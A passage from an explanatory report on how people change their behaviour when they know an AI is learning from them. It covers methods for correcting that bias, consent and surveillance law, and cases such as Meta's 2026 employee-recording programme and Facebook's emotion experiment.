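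Group b is the weakest part of the design, because workers may not believe that the recordings won't train an AI. They have some reason for doubt. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, reports that researchers at three American universities found that some of the most common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. After a leak like the one at Meta that Business Standard reported, staff may also distrust promises about their data.

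Suppose half of group b suspect that they are training an AI for other offices, and clean 80% of the time like group c. The rate in group b rises from 72% to 76%, which raises the estimated watching step from 0.54 to 0.75 and lowers the estimated teaching step from 0.44 to 0.23. If they instead suspect that the AI is for their own office and behave like group d, the estimated teaching step falls to 0.09, and the developer may decide that nobody is teaching. The total stays at 1.33 in both cases, so the developer can still correct for the whole change but can't tell what caused it. Suspicion in group a is worse, because it raises the baseline and makes the whole correction too small.

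A believable alternative purpose should reduce the suspicion, provided it is true. The company might explain that it is counting coffees to plan repairs and will delete the records on Friday. The developer can also ask everyone, once the recording is over, what they thought it was for. If half of group b say "AI", and they behaved like group c but would otherwise have been typical, the rate without suspicion is

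$$\frac{0.76 - 0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5} = 0.72$$

### Signs that tell the causes apart

A developer without a trustworthy group b has to look for the causes in the behaviour itself. Asking people why they acted as they did might help, but they may not know.

| Sign | Being watched | Teaching | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which acts change | Those an onlooker would notice and judge | Those that make the rule clear, including exaggeration and repetition | Those the person thinks will move the AI's conclusion |
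| Does the change track the demonstrator's payoff? | No | Hardly, though teaching may stop if it costs too much | Yes, and it can reverse |
| Does it fade? | Soon after an observer leaves, and perhaps as people get used to a sensor | As the AI seems to understand, with a return after it makes a mistake | Not while the AI is still learning, unless the norm already suits the person |

The office fridge can be used to test the first sign, because a sensor inside it could identify who wiped up spilled milk when colleagues can't. If workers know about the sensor and only the coffee machine gets cleaner, they are probably worried about what their colleagues think. If the fridge gets cleaner too, it is more likely that they are trying to teach the AI, although some people may feel watched by a sensor alone.

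The developer can test whether the change in behavior depends on the payoff by varying what people stand to gain. Suppose some workers hear that the AI will send reminders to anyone who leaves the machine dirty, and others hear that the company will hire a cleaner if the AI finds that people don't clean. Workers in the second group who dislike cleaning can gain by leaving the machine dirty, so if workers are steering the AI, that group should clean less often than the first. Both messages would have to be true. Treiman and colleagues used the same logic in 2025, when they made accepting unfair offers pay off twice.

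The Frankfurt experiments include a less obvious version of this test. In one group, the dictator and receiver might have their payoffs from the algorithm's decision swapped. In another, the algorithm also decided for a future pair, and the possible swap affected only a smaller, later payment. Klockmann and colleagues calculated that a dictator who cared only about money would choose the selfish option in 70% of games under the first arrangement and 80% under the second. Actual dictators chose it less often under the second, in 59% of games compared with 64%. Self-interest can't explain that difference, so the dictators may have been thinking of the future pair. But the evidence is weak (p = 0.08), and the result of a stricter analysis of games with conflicting interests didn't hold up under the strongest corrections for multiple comparisons.

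How long people take to decide might be another clue. Dictators who stood to gain from a future dictator's payoff chose much as others did but took 9.9 seconds per choice. Those who trained an algorithm for a future pair but had no stake in that pair's payoffs took 11.9 seconds. When dictators might instead receive the future receiver's payoff, they took 13.9 seconds. Klockmann and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and a slow choice could reflect concern for others as easily as calculation.

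Whether the change fades is the least dependable sign of its cause, because people who have trained an AI can keep behaving differently after the training ends. If the change disappears when a human observer leaves, that is fairly good evidence that being watched caused it, but a change that persists could have any of the three causes.

### Putting bounds on the wish to please

Workers who hear that an AI is learning office norms may guess that the company hopes for a clean machine, and clean it as a favour. Economists call this *experimenter demand*, where participants guess what the researcher wants and try to provide it. It could inflate any of the steps, since each message gives workers a new clue about what the company wants.

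A researcher can't see how much of this is going on. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, therefore create more of it on purpose. They give some participants a hint to do more of something and others a hint to do less. If these deliberate hints are stronger than any hint already present in the study, the behaviour that people would show without trying to please anyone must lie between the two results:

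$$a^- \le a \le a^+$$

Here $a$ is the natural behaviour, $a^-$ is the average after a hint to do less, and $a^+$ is the average after a hint to do more. The method also works for the difference between two groups, 0 and 1. The smallest difference compatible with the hints is $a_1^- - a_0^+$ and the largest is $a_1^+ - a_0^-$.

de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games. Their weak hint was a prediction, such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than they normally would. This was honest, since the researchers did expect people who read it to invest more. The strong hint was a request: "You will do us a favor if you" give more, or less, than normal.

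The gap between "more" and "less" averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak hints and 0.6 with the strong ones. With weak hints, the gap varied by task, from almost nothing for unpaid effort to 0.29 standard deviations. It was among the largest for dictators and ultimatum-game responders, at 0.2 to 0.3.

Treiman and colleagues found differences of 0.36 to 0.69 standard deviations among responders who were training an AI. A cue no stronger than the weak hint would probably not explain all of that, but a cue as strong as a request for a favour could. The message "Offer used to train AI", which appeared on the screen before every offer, is arguably between the two in strength.

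De Quidt and colleagues also bounded the effect of paying people by results in a task where they pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The effect was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak hints, and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please can't fully explain the effect of pay.

To do the same in the office, the developer could split groups b and c in two and add a line to each notice, telling one subgroup that people who read it will clean more than they normally would and the other that they will clean less. Suppose the rates are 75% and 69% in group b, and 82% and 77% in group c (invented figures, with gaps close to the average for weak hints). Comparing 77% with 75% gives the smallest estimate of the teaching step, 0.11 in log-odds, and comparing 82% with 69% gives the largest, 0.72. The original estimate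 of 0.44 is near the middle of this range, but the true value could be a quarter of that, even before allowing for sampling error.

A cheaper version has the same people do the task without a hint, then repeat it at the end with one. In one such experiment with strong hints, about 65% of participants moved in the direction of the hint, 30% didn't change and 5% moved in the opposite direction. The differences between the two attempts were similar to those between separate groups, so a developer may not need to recruit extra people.

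The bounds assume that most people want to please, so it matters that only a small share of people defied the hint. That assumption is plausible for paid participants in an online study, but less so for staff who have just signed a petition against the recording. If enough of them do the opposite of what the company wants, the bounds may no longer contain the natural behaviour. The bounds can also fail if people have learned to distrust researchers and ignore the hints.

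The bounds also don't cover every reason people act differently. The hints change what workers think the company wants, but not whether they feel watched or what they stand to gain from a lax norm.

It is also unclear whether a wish to please is an error when the developer is the employer. De Quidt and colleagues point out that the real-world response to a pay scheme may include a response to what the employer seems to want. Even on an ordinary day, office workers know that the company would like a clean coffee machine. A developer who wants to predict ordinary conduct should therefore remove only the extra eagerness that the announcement causes.

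### Correcting with a small unaware sample

A developer who doesn't need to know why behaviour changed can skip groups b and c and only compare a large sample of people who know about the AI with a small sample who don't.

Suppose 60 of 100 unaware workers clean the machine. The estimate of $w$ is 1.41, as before, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}} = 0.20$$

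The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.0 to 1.8. If the developer also has 10,000 workers who know about the AI, and 85% of them clean, their interval is 2.68 to 2.79. That interval is much narrower but far from the value for ordinary conduct. The 100 unaware workers are enough to rule out the aware workers' estimate of 2.73.

Pooling the two samples would lose this information. In the pooled sample, 8,560 of 10,100 workers clean, or 84.8%, which gives a $w$ of 2.72. The unaware workers barely affect this estimate because there are so few of them. The developer should keep the samples separate and use the difference between them to estimate $k$, which here is 1.33 with an interval of about 0.9 to 1.7.

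Subtracting that $k$ from the large sample's 2.73 gives back the small sample's 1.41, so the 10,000 aware workers add nothing for this coffee machine. They become useful when the developer applies the correction somewhere that has no unaware sample. If 90% of aware workers clean the machine in another building, the log-odds are 2.20, and subtracting 1.33 leaves 0.87, or a cleaning rate of 70%. The uncertainty in $k$ alone gives a range of 61% to 78%.

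This works only if the announcement has the same effect in both places. Subtracting 1.33 for the office fridge would be a mistake, because the announcement changed nothing there. A developer who wants to learn several norms should collect at least a few recordings of unaware demonstrators for each norm, or for one visible and one hidden norm to see how much the correction varies.

A small unaware sample gives a better estimate than a large aware one only if being watched changes behaviour enough. With 20 unaware workers, the standard error of $w$ would be about 0.46, a third of the 1.33 error in the aware sample. But if being watched changed behaviour only by McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne's average odds ratio of 1.21, the error in the aware sample would be 0.19. The developer would then need more than about 115 unaware workers before the unaware sample typically gave the closer estimate.

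These figures again depend on each recording coming from a different person. If the 100 coffees made by unaware workers came from 10 people who made 10 each, and two coffees by the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen to roughly 0.5 to 2.3. That interval still excludes 2.73, but the developer could learn little else from it.

### How the correction goes wrong

People who have trained an AI before may not give an accurate baseline, even if they know nothing about the current one, because the changed behaviour can persist, as it did in a 2024 study by Treiman and colleagues. If 30 of the 100 unaware workers carry over the habit from an earlier project and clean 85% of the time, the baseline rises to 67.5%. The estimate of $k$ then falls to 1.00, so the corrected norm is still too strict.

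The developer should therefore record the baseline first and leave out people with earlier experience. In their online experiments, de Quidt and colleagues flagged the accounts of previous participants to exclude them, but eventually ran short of new people. In two of the experiments, only about 36% of participants were new. Leaving out the repeat participants hardly changed the results, although they had only seen hints and hadn't trained an AI. As more people use software that learns from them, workers without that experience will be harder to find.

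Workers in different groups also talk to each other. If 40% of the unaware workers hear about the AI and start to clean like group d, the baseline becomes 70% and the estimate of $k$ drops to 0.89. The effect can also spread without conversation, because people who find a clean machine may be more inclined to leave it clean, just as drivers in the hospital garage were less likely to litter a clean floor. Groups can also mix online. Treiman and colleagues had to exclude seven people from their 2023 experiments who had refreshed the web page and landed in a second group.

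Assigning whole floors or buildings to a group, instead of individuals, reduces this mixing. It also lets each kitchen have its own notice, which is hard to arrange when people in different groups share a machine. However, the study has to be bigger, because people on the same floor tend to behave alike. With 20 workers to a floor and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, each floor provides about as much information as 10 unrelated workers.

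The unaware sample may also contain different sorts of people from the aware one. A developer might recruit volunteers for a study of office life without mentioning an AI, and people who volunteer for studies may be more conscientious than their colleagues. If the volunteers clean 70% of the time when unaware and the staff as a whole clean 60%, comparing the volunteers with aware staff again gives a $k$ of 0.89, this time because of who was sampled. The developer can avoid this by recruiting everyone in the same way and dividing them into groups afterwards. The estimate of $k$ is then right for people who volunteer, though perhaps not for those who don't.

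People can also opt out after hearing what the recording is for. According to *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026), staff at Meta could ask to pause the tracking for half an hour at a time or request permanent exclusion, though Meta seemed unlikely to grant exclusion to everyone. These options let people choose which parts of their behaviour an AI learns from, and people who know about the AI have more reason to use them.

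The developer should therefore count the gaps in each group. If 10 out of 100 workers pause the sensor and 60 of the other 90 clean, the recorded cleaning rate is 67%. The rate for all 100 is between 60% and 70%, depending on what the missing 10 did, and it is 60% if they all paused the sensor so that they could leave without cleaning and not be recorded.

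## Consent, law and what happens when covert observation is discovered

A developer who wants a true baseline has to record people who don't know about any recording. The law often forbids this when the records identify people at work, but it is more permissive about anonymous counts and, in the United States, about recording behaviour in public places.

### Research without consent in the United States

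The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it more widely, but it usually does not cover a company that funds its own product development.

Under the version of the US Common Rule in force since January 2019, researchers may observe adults' public behaviour without the usual consent procedure if their records don't readily identify anyone, or if disclosure couldn't expose people to legal trouble or damage their jobs or reputations. Counting how many visitors cross the grass in a park would qualify. Behaviour is private where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it. An office kitchen is hard to classify, because colleagues walk in all the time but few people expect a sensor to record them there.

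For private behaviour, an ethics board can waive consent if the study carries minimal risk, the researchers couldn't practicably do it otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers who want identifiable records must also show that they couldn't practicably do the study without them, and where appropriate they should inform people afterwards. A study of how people act when they don't know about an AI can't tell them about it beforehand, so the condition on identifiable records is probably the hardest to meet.

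The Common Rule also allows *authorised deception*, in which adults agree beforehand to be misled about a study's purpose or kept unaware of it. This provision covers brief, harmless experiments, not months of recording at work. People who have agreed to be misled will also wonder what the study is really about, which is a problem for researchers who need unaware participants.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, which the association has been working to replace, applies to its members regardless of who funds their research. It lets them skip consent for *naturalistic observation*, which means watching people in their ordinary surroundings without interfering. This is allowed only if the study is unlikely to distress or harm anyone, disclosing the data would not endanger people's jobs or reputations, and the data stay confidential. Members may also skip consent for studies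 of how organisations work if the studies put nobody's employment at risk. The code generally requires consent for recording voices or images outside public places.

Psychologists who deceive participants must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let people withdraw their data. Workers who left the coffee machine dirty have the most reason to withdraw, so the remaining data would exaggerate how often people clean it. Once the psychologists have explained the study, they can't use the same workers as an unaware sample again.

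### Identifiable people in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever data relate to an identifiable person, even in a public place. An organisation that collects such data directly from people must tell them at the time why it is collecting the data, on what legal basis, and how long it will keep the data. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this duty to body cameras that ticket inspectors wore in Stockholm.

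The Stockholm ruling matters for covert research because it treats camera footage as data collected directly from the person filmed. The GDPR excuses researchers from informing people about data obtained from somebody else if telling them would seriously impair the research, but it has no such exception for data collected directly. The European Commission proposed adding such an exception in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) reported that the package was still under discussion in May 2026. The Commission told Carolan that the package would clarify how companies may use data in AI training, while Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, feared that it would severely weaken workers' digital rights.

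The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. A sensor that only counts how often somebody cleans the coffee machine, without recording times, images or badge numbers, may collect no personal data. The count would give the developer the 60% needed to correct the aware workers' figure. The developer couldn't tell from the count whether 100 coffees came from 100 people or from 10, and so would have to be cautious about the margin of error.

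The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, a category that includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An AI that reminds individual workers to clean up might therefore be covered, while one that only tells new employees about the office's habits probably isn't. Because the duty concerns using the system, it wouldn't by itself require a notice while the developer is still collecting demonstrations. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems in employment until December 2027. On that timetable, employers don't yet have this duty, but their duties under the GDPR already apply.

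### Hidden monitoring at work

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 countries, ruled on secret monitoring by employers in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a leading case. A company had read an engineer's messages, including some to his fiancée and brother, on an account meant for talking to customers, and dismissed him for using it privately. He knew that the company banned private use, but it hadn't told him beforehand that it might read his messages. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave clear advance notice of monitoring, how far the monitoring went, what reason the employer had for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

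*López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019) reached the opposite result. A supermarket was losing stock, nearly €25,000 worth in the worst month. The manager installed visible cameras and told the staff about them, but also hid others above the tills and caught several employees stealing. The court accepted the secrecy because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the losses were large and the hidden filming lasted only ten days. It also noted that people can expect less privacy at a till, where customers come and go, than in an office or a toilet.

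*López Ribalda* offers little support for secretly recording people to learn a norm, because the developer usually doesn't suspect anyone of wrongdoing. However, *Bărbulescu* refers to notice that monitoring is possible, and such notice needn't specify the exact days.

US employers have more freedom. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require notice of electronic monitoring, and California requires larger businesses to tell employees what personal information they collect and why. Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026) notes that US workers otherwise have few protections against employer surveillance.

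### Old records and a new purpose

A company may already have the data it needs. Suppose the coffee machine has kept a maintenance log for two years, recording who made each coffee and whether they ran the cleaning cycle afterwards. Nobody was thinking about an AI while making those coffees, so the log is a sample of unaware behavior.

Using a log collected for planning repairs to train an AI can still be unlawful. Under the GDPR, a new purpose must be compatible with the original one unless people consent or a law allows it, and the company must tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it. Scientific research normally counts as compatible if it has suitable safeguards, but training a commercial product may not count as research. If the company promised to delete the log after planning repairs, keeping it for training would also break that promise. In the US, the Federal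 Trade Commission warned in 2024 that a company that quietly changes its terms to use customers' data for AI training may be acting unfairly or deceptively.

Telling people about old records has a large advantage over telling them about new ones, because they can refuse permission but can no longer change what they did. To take invented figures, suppose the company asks 100 workers, 60 of whom clean the machine, for permission to use the log. If 57 of those 60 agree, and 30 of the other 40 do, the cleaning rate in the log will be 57 out of 87, or 66%. That is 6 points above the true rate, compared with 25 points if the company had announced the AI before recording. So where old records exist, a developer can ask permission and still get fairly accurate data.

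### Respect for demonstrators and the value of accuracy

The main moral objection to covert observation is that the people it records may have to live under the norm the AI learns from them. If workers don't know that a sensor is recording whether they clean a shared machine, they can't explain that they leave it dirty only when there is a queue, object to being reminded to clean it, or refuse to help build a system they dislike, even though the developer depends on them for the norm.

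One argument against requiring consent is that people learn norms from each other all the time without asking. A new employee watches what colleagues do in the kitchen and copies it. But a new employee doesn't keep a permanent record or send reminders to a thousand people, so the comparison is limited. A better argument is that asking each person for permission can produce a norm that is less fair to the group. If the workers who rarely clean opt out, the AI will learn the habits of the most conscientious and apply them to everyone, including those who opted out.

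The argument for observing people secretly is that it gives a more accurate picture of what they do. Secret observers at the hospital in Taiwan recorded much less hand cleaning than open ones did, and patients are safer if the hospital knows the lower figure. Accuracy can also benefit the people being observed, because an office AI that has learned $w = 2.73$ will hold the workers to a stricter standard than they normally apply to each other.

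This argument is much stronger for infections than for dirty coffee machines, and a company can easily mistake its own commercial interest for the public's. The argument also tends to justify less observation than a developer might want. The hospital needs to know how often staff clean their hands, but not which nurse forgot, and the need for accuracy can't justify secretly recording individuals where an anonymous tally would do.

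The conflict remains for some norms because a tally can't capture them. For example, an AI learning when it is rude to interrupt a colleague has to hear people's voices. The objection from respect seems stronger the more the AI will act on such a norm towards the people it observed, whereas researchers who only want to describe how often people interrupt each other impose nothing on those people.

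### Meta's recording of its employees

Meta's Model Capability Initiative is the best-documented recent case of a company recording its own staff to train AI. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the April 2026 memo told employees they could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson said Meta wouldn't use the data to assess performance or for any purpose other than training.

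Employees asked whether they could opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered that there was no opt-out on a company laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. When employees raised concerns about the tool recording Gmail, Bosworth replied that it might be best not to check personal email at work. At a staff meeting on 30 April, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg assured employees that "no human is looking at or watching" what people did on their computers, according to Common Dreams.

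Such assurances were harder to accept because Meta was about to lay off some 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. On 12 May, about a week before the layoffs, employees found flyers in several US offices that called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that the flyers cited the right to organise under US labour law and directed staff to the petition against the programme.

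In early June, internal documents showed that the recording went further than the first announcement had suggested. According to a Reuters report carried by Allwork.Space, the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites, and captured messages that staff outside the US sent to American colleagues. Meta had told those staff about this. It also said that it couldn't look up or delete one person's records because it separated the data from employees' identities. The GDPR restricts the reuse of personal data for incompatible purposes, and a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB argued that feeding a work chat into an AI model was incompatible with the purpose of the original message. Meta told its Irish regulator that data on EU staff were not part of the tool's "primary purpose".

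Later that month, Meta introduced the half-hour pauses and the exemptions, but its memo didn't give the criteria for an exemption (The Next Web, *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*).

Then the data leaked inside the company. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta discovered the problem on 18 June and addressed it within four hours, but the fix didn't last. A security notice on 22 June listed 45,000 exposed database tables, containing data that included private conversations and performance data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Bosworth admitted the programme had fallen short of its own privacy review. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had accessed the data improperly, and suspended the programme the same day.

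In July, 26 employees who were losing their jobs sued Meta. They claim that it used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose whom to lay off, and that this penalised people who had been on medical or family leave. Meta replied that the claims lacked merit and that people, not AI, had made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Business Standard reports that Meta had not cancelled it but would make participation optional if it returned.

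Meta announced the recording, so the case doesn't show how people react when they discover they were recorded secretly. However, the employees allege in their complaint that Meta deployed the monitoring and only "later announced" it under its present name, according to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. If so, the earliest recordings may have been covert.

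The case shows that people can be told about a recording without consenting to it. Staff knew about the tool, but for two months they could avoid it only by not using their work computers. Carolan argues that even a free choice might not have meant much just before a round of layoffs.

It also shows why workers may not believe the purpose stated in a notice. The workers in this case could not check that nobody would use the data to assess them, and some now allege that somebody did.

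The announcement probably also changed the recordings. Employees who followed Bosworth's advice stopped reading personal email at work, and those who used the pause button kept tasks such as booking a personal appointment out of the recordings. An AI trained on these recordings might therefore model Meta's staff as never dealing with private matters during the day. Nobody has published a comparison with how employees used their computers before April, so the size of any change is unknown. The case does not show that announced recording must provoke a revolt, since Meta's recording was also compulsory and came alongside layoffs and a leak.

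### Facebook's emotion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a secret experiment that the company, then called Facebook, ran on 689,003 users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones, then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

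None of the users knew they were part of an experiment. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account. Forbes then reported that the policy hadn't mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Many users were furious, a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and a senior Facebook executive apologised for how poorly the company had communicated the study.

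The journal published an expression of concern that the data collection might not have respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out, though it accepted that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had decided that its own ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In October 2014, Facebook announced stricter internal reviews of its research.

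Some of the anger at Facebook's experiment was about manipulation, because it changed what people saw. A hidden sensor on a coffee machine only records, so it would presumably provoke less anger. But employees depend on their employer more than most users depended on Facebook. The Facebook case is still relevant because a clause in a document few people read gave the company an argument about consent but didn't prevent the backlash.

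### Why secrecy wears out

A covert study can come to light through an ordinary mistake. Managers at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg kept detailed notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. In 2019 a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for a few hours, and in 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million. If each covert project had a 10% chance of discovery (an invented figure), a company that ran ten of them would have a 65% chance of being caught at least once.

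Discovering covert observation can damage the data that people supply later. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, deceived some participants in an experiment, told them so afterwards, and invited everybody to another study. The deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. Economists generally forbid deception in their experiments because it makes people less likely to believe the next researcher.

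News of covert observation can change the behavior of people who weren't in the study. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 reports of mass surveillance by the US government. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30%. Other news may have contributed, but the drop is consistent with many people changing what they read because they thought they might be watched.

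The office model can estimate what such suspicion does to a baseline. Let $q$ be the probability that workers give to an AI learning from them at any moment, and suppose they respond in proportion. Then

$$P(\text{clean} \mid q) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w + qk - 1))}$$

With $w = 1.41$ and $k = 1.33$ as before, the table shows how often workers clean the machine when nobody has told them about an AI. The last column gives the $k$ that a developer would calculate by comparing them with workers who do know, 85% of whom clean. (All the figures are illustrations.)

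| Suspected chance of being learned from | Share who clean | Estimated $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1.33 |
| 10% | 63% | 1.20 |
| 25% | 68% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 74% | 0.66 |
| 75% | 80% | 0.33 |

If workers think there is an even chance that an AI is learning from them, the cleaning rate rises from 60% to about 74%. The developer then finds only half of the announcement's true effect, and the "corrected" norm is still too strict. The rate is similar, at 72.5%, if half of the workers are certain that one is learning from them and the other half never think of it.

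Workers can suspect they are being recorded even when no sensor is present. Once they hear that their company hid sensors in some kitchens, they have reason to suspect every kitchen, and staff at other companies may start to wonder too. The first developer to record people secretly may get a clean baseline but make one harder to get for everyone who needs it later. Even an honest promise that nobody is recording may not restore it. Bussewitz reports that privacy advocates already tell workers to expect some monitoring on any machine their employer issues.

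The drift could well be smaller than the table implies, because workers who suspect they are being observed may not think about it while making coffee. Several of the people with smart radiator valves knew the system was learning and still didn't think about it when they changed the temperature. Suspicion could also lower the rate if workers resent the company enough to stop cleaning up for it.

The same formula suggests that people could agree to be recorded and still behave almost as they would if they were unaware of it. Suppose the company announces that it will record the coffee machine for four weeks in the coming year, without saying which four, and the staff agree. Any given week has a 4 in 52 chance of being recorded, or about 8%. If workers respond in proportion to that chance, the cleaning rate rises only from 60% to 62%. They might overestimate the chance, especially in the first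 weeks after the announcement, so the company would do better to start recording later in the year.

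## Choosing between covert observation and announced teaching

The choice between covert observation and announced teaching depends on what the developer wants to learn. Announced teaching is a biased guide to how people ordinarily act, since they behave differently when they know an AI is learning from them. Covert observation records ordinary behavior, but people are sometimes careless or give in to temptation, so it is a biased guide to what they approve of. Neither is enough for a developer who wants to know how people would like an AI to behave.

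### How the target changes the answer

Suppose the developer in the office can have either 1,000 observations of workers who know about the AI or 100 of workers who don't. The table gives the typical error in $w$, which combines the bias with the random error, and then repeats the calculation with a hundred times as much data. (The figures are illustrations, and assume that every observation comes from a different worker.)

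| Target | True $w$ | 1,000 aware | 100,000 aware | 100 unaware | 10,000 unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What workers do when unaware (60% clean) | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| The level they teach (85%) | 2.73 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| What they approve of, read loosely (95%) | 3.94 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

More data help only when the sample measures the behavior being estimated. The small sample of unaware workers is more than six times as accurate as the large sample of aware workers for forecasting ordinary conduct, but the large sample is about 15 times as accurate as the small one for estimating the level that workers teach.

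The middle row slightly overstates the case for announced teaching because it counts the whole 85% as a lesson. If self-interest accounts for 0.35 of the announcement's effect, as in the four-group example, the taught level is 2.39. The aware sample is then off by about 0.35 and the unaware sample by about 1, so the aware sample is still closer.

Both samples are too low in the bottom row because people can agree that everyone should clean without making the effort themselves, even when they are setting an example. A developer who wants to know what people approve of should therefore also ask them.

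### What a change in behaviour can reveal

How people change their behavior when watched can be evidence of what they approve of. Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, studied doctors in the Arusha region of Tanzania while a doctor from the research team sat in on their consultations. The average doctor completed about half of the recommended questions and examinations, and 10 percentage points more when the observer first arrived.

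Laboratory tests were harder to judge, since a doctor who orders few may be careless and one who orders many may be selling patients tests they don't need. Most doctors ordered more tests when the observer arrived, but doctors at one organisation already suspected of overselling ordered fewer. An AI that learned only from that organisation's records of unobserved visits would have learned to order the extra tests. The drop under observation suggests that the doctors didn't think ordering them was proper.

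This evidence comes from a single organisation, and it shows what doctors expected a colleague to approve of, which may differ from their own view. Inferring disapproval from hiding can also be mistaken, because office workers who hide an acceptable shortcut, such as leaving the coffee machine dirty when there is a queue, would seem to disapprove of it.

### Real trade-offs and rare situations

Covert records are attractive mainly because they show people making real choices. Someone who cleans the machine when they are late for a meeting gives better evidence that they care than someone who cleans it for a demonstration. Ordinary records also contain exceptions that nobody would think to teach. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on drivers who kept correcting an automated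 speed system in a few particular curves on their commute but not in similar curves elsewhere. A driver asked to demonstrate good cornering would probably not mention those exceptions.

But a record of a choice doesn't include the reason for it. A worker who walks off may be making a sensible exception or may be lazy, and the sensor records the same thing either way. Ordinary conduct can also fall well below people's own standards. Leonard and Masatu recount earlier studies in which most doctors took far more care over a test case than over their real patients, so they knew what good practice was and often didn't follow it.

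Teaching gives the learner more information per example. In the park, a literal learner gets about as much evidence for "keep off the grass" from five walks by teachers as from eight ordinary walks. Teaching can also show things that ordinary behaviour leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person who makes coffee efficiently never shows a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate too long. If the office machine leaks once in every 2,000 coffees (an invented figure), 100 ordinary recordings have about a 5% chance of including a leak, but a teacher can act one out in a minute.

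The extra information from announced teaching mainly helps a learner choose between rules, rather than judge how much people care. People responding to a staged leak show what they think they should do about one. But they aren't late for a meeting, as they might be when they find a real leak, and some of them would leave a real one for somebody else.

Records from covert observation and announced teaching have different gaps, and a developer can't fill the gaps in one kind by collecting more of it. Medical researchers have reached a similar view about measuring the quality of care. In *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies that compared such methods directly, along with eight earlier reviews. They found no gold standard and suggested choosing a method to suit the question or combining several.

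### When people want a machine to act differently

Much of the evidence on whether people want machines to copy them comes from research on cars. Engineers often assume that people do want this. *STAGE* (2026), which describes a system for personalised automated driving, still argues that the car should closely match the user's own driving.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes and turning at junctions. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing out telltale wobbles.

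On average, the students preferred the car to drive more defensively than they did (p = 0.01). On each task, at least 80% liked best the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% misidentified their own.

The study was small, and its main test counted each student's choices on different tasks as separate data points, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The pattern also varied. In one lane-changing task, the students on average chose a slightly less cautious style than their own, though the difference wasn't significant.

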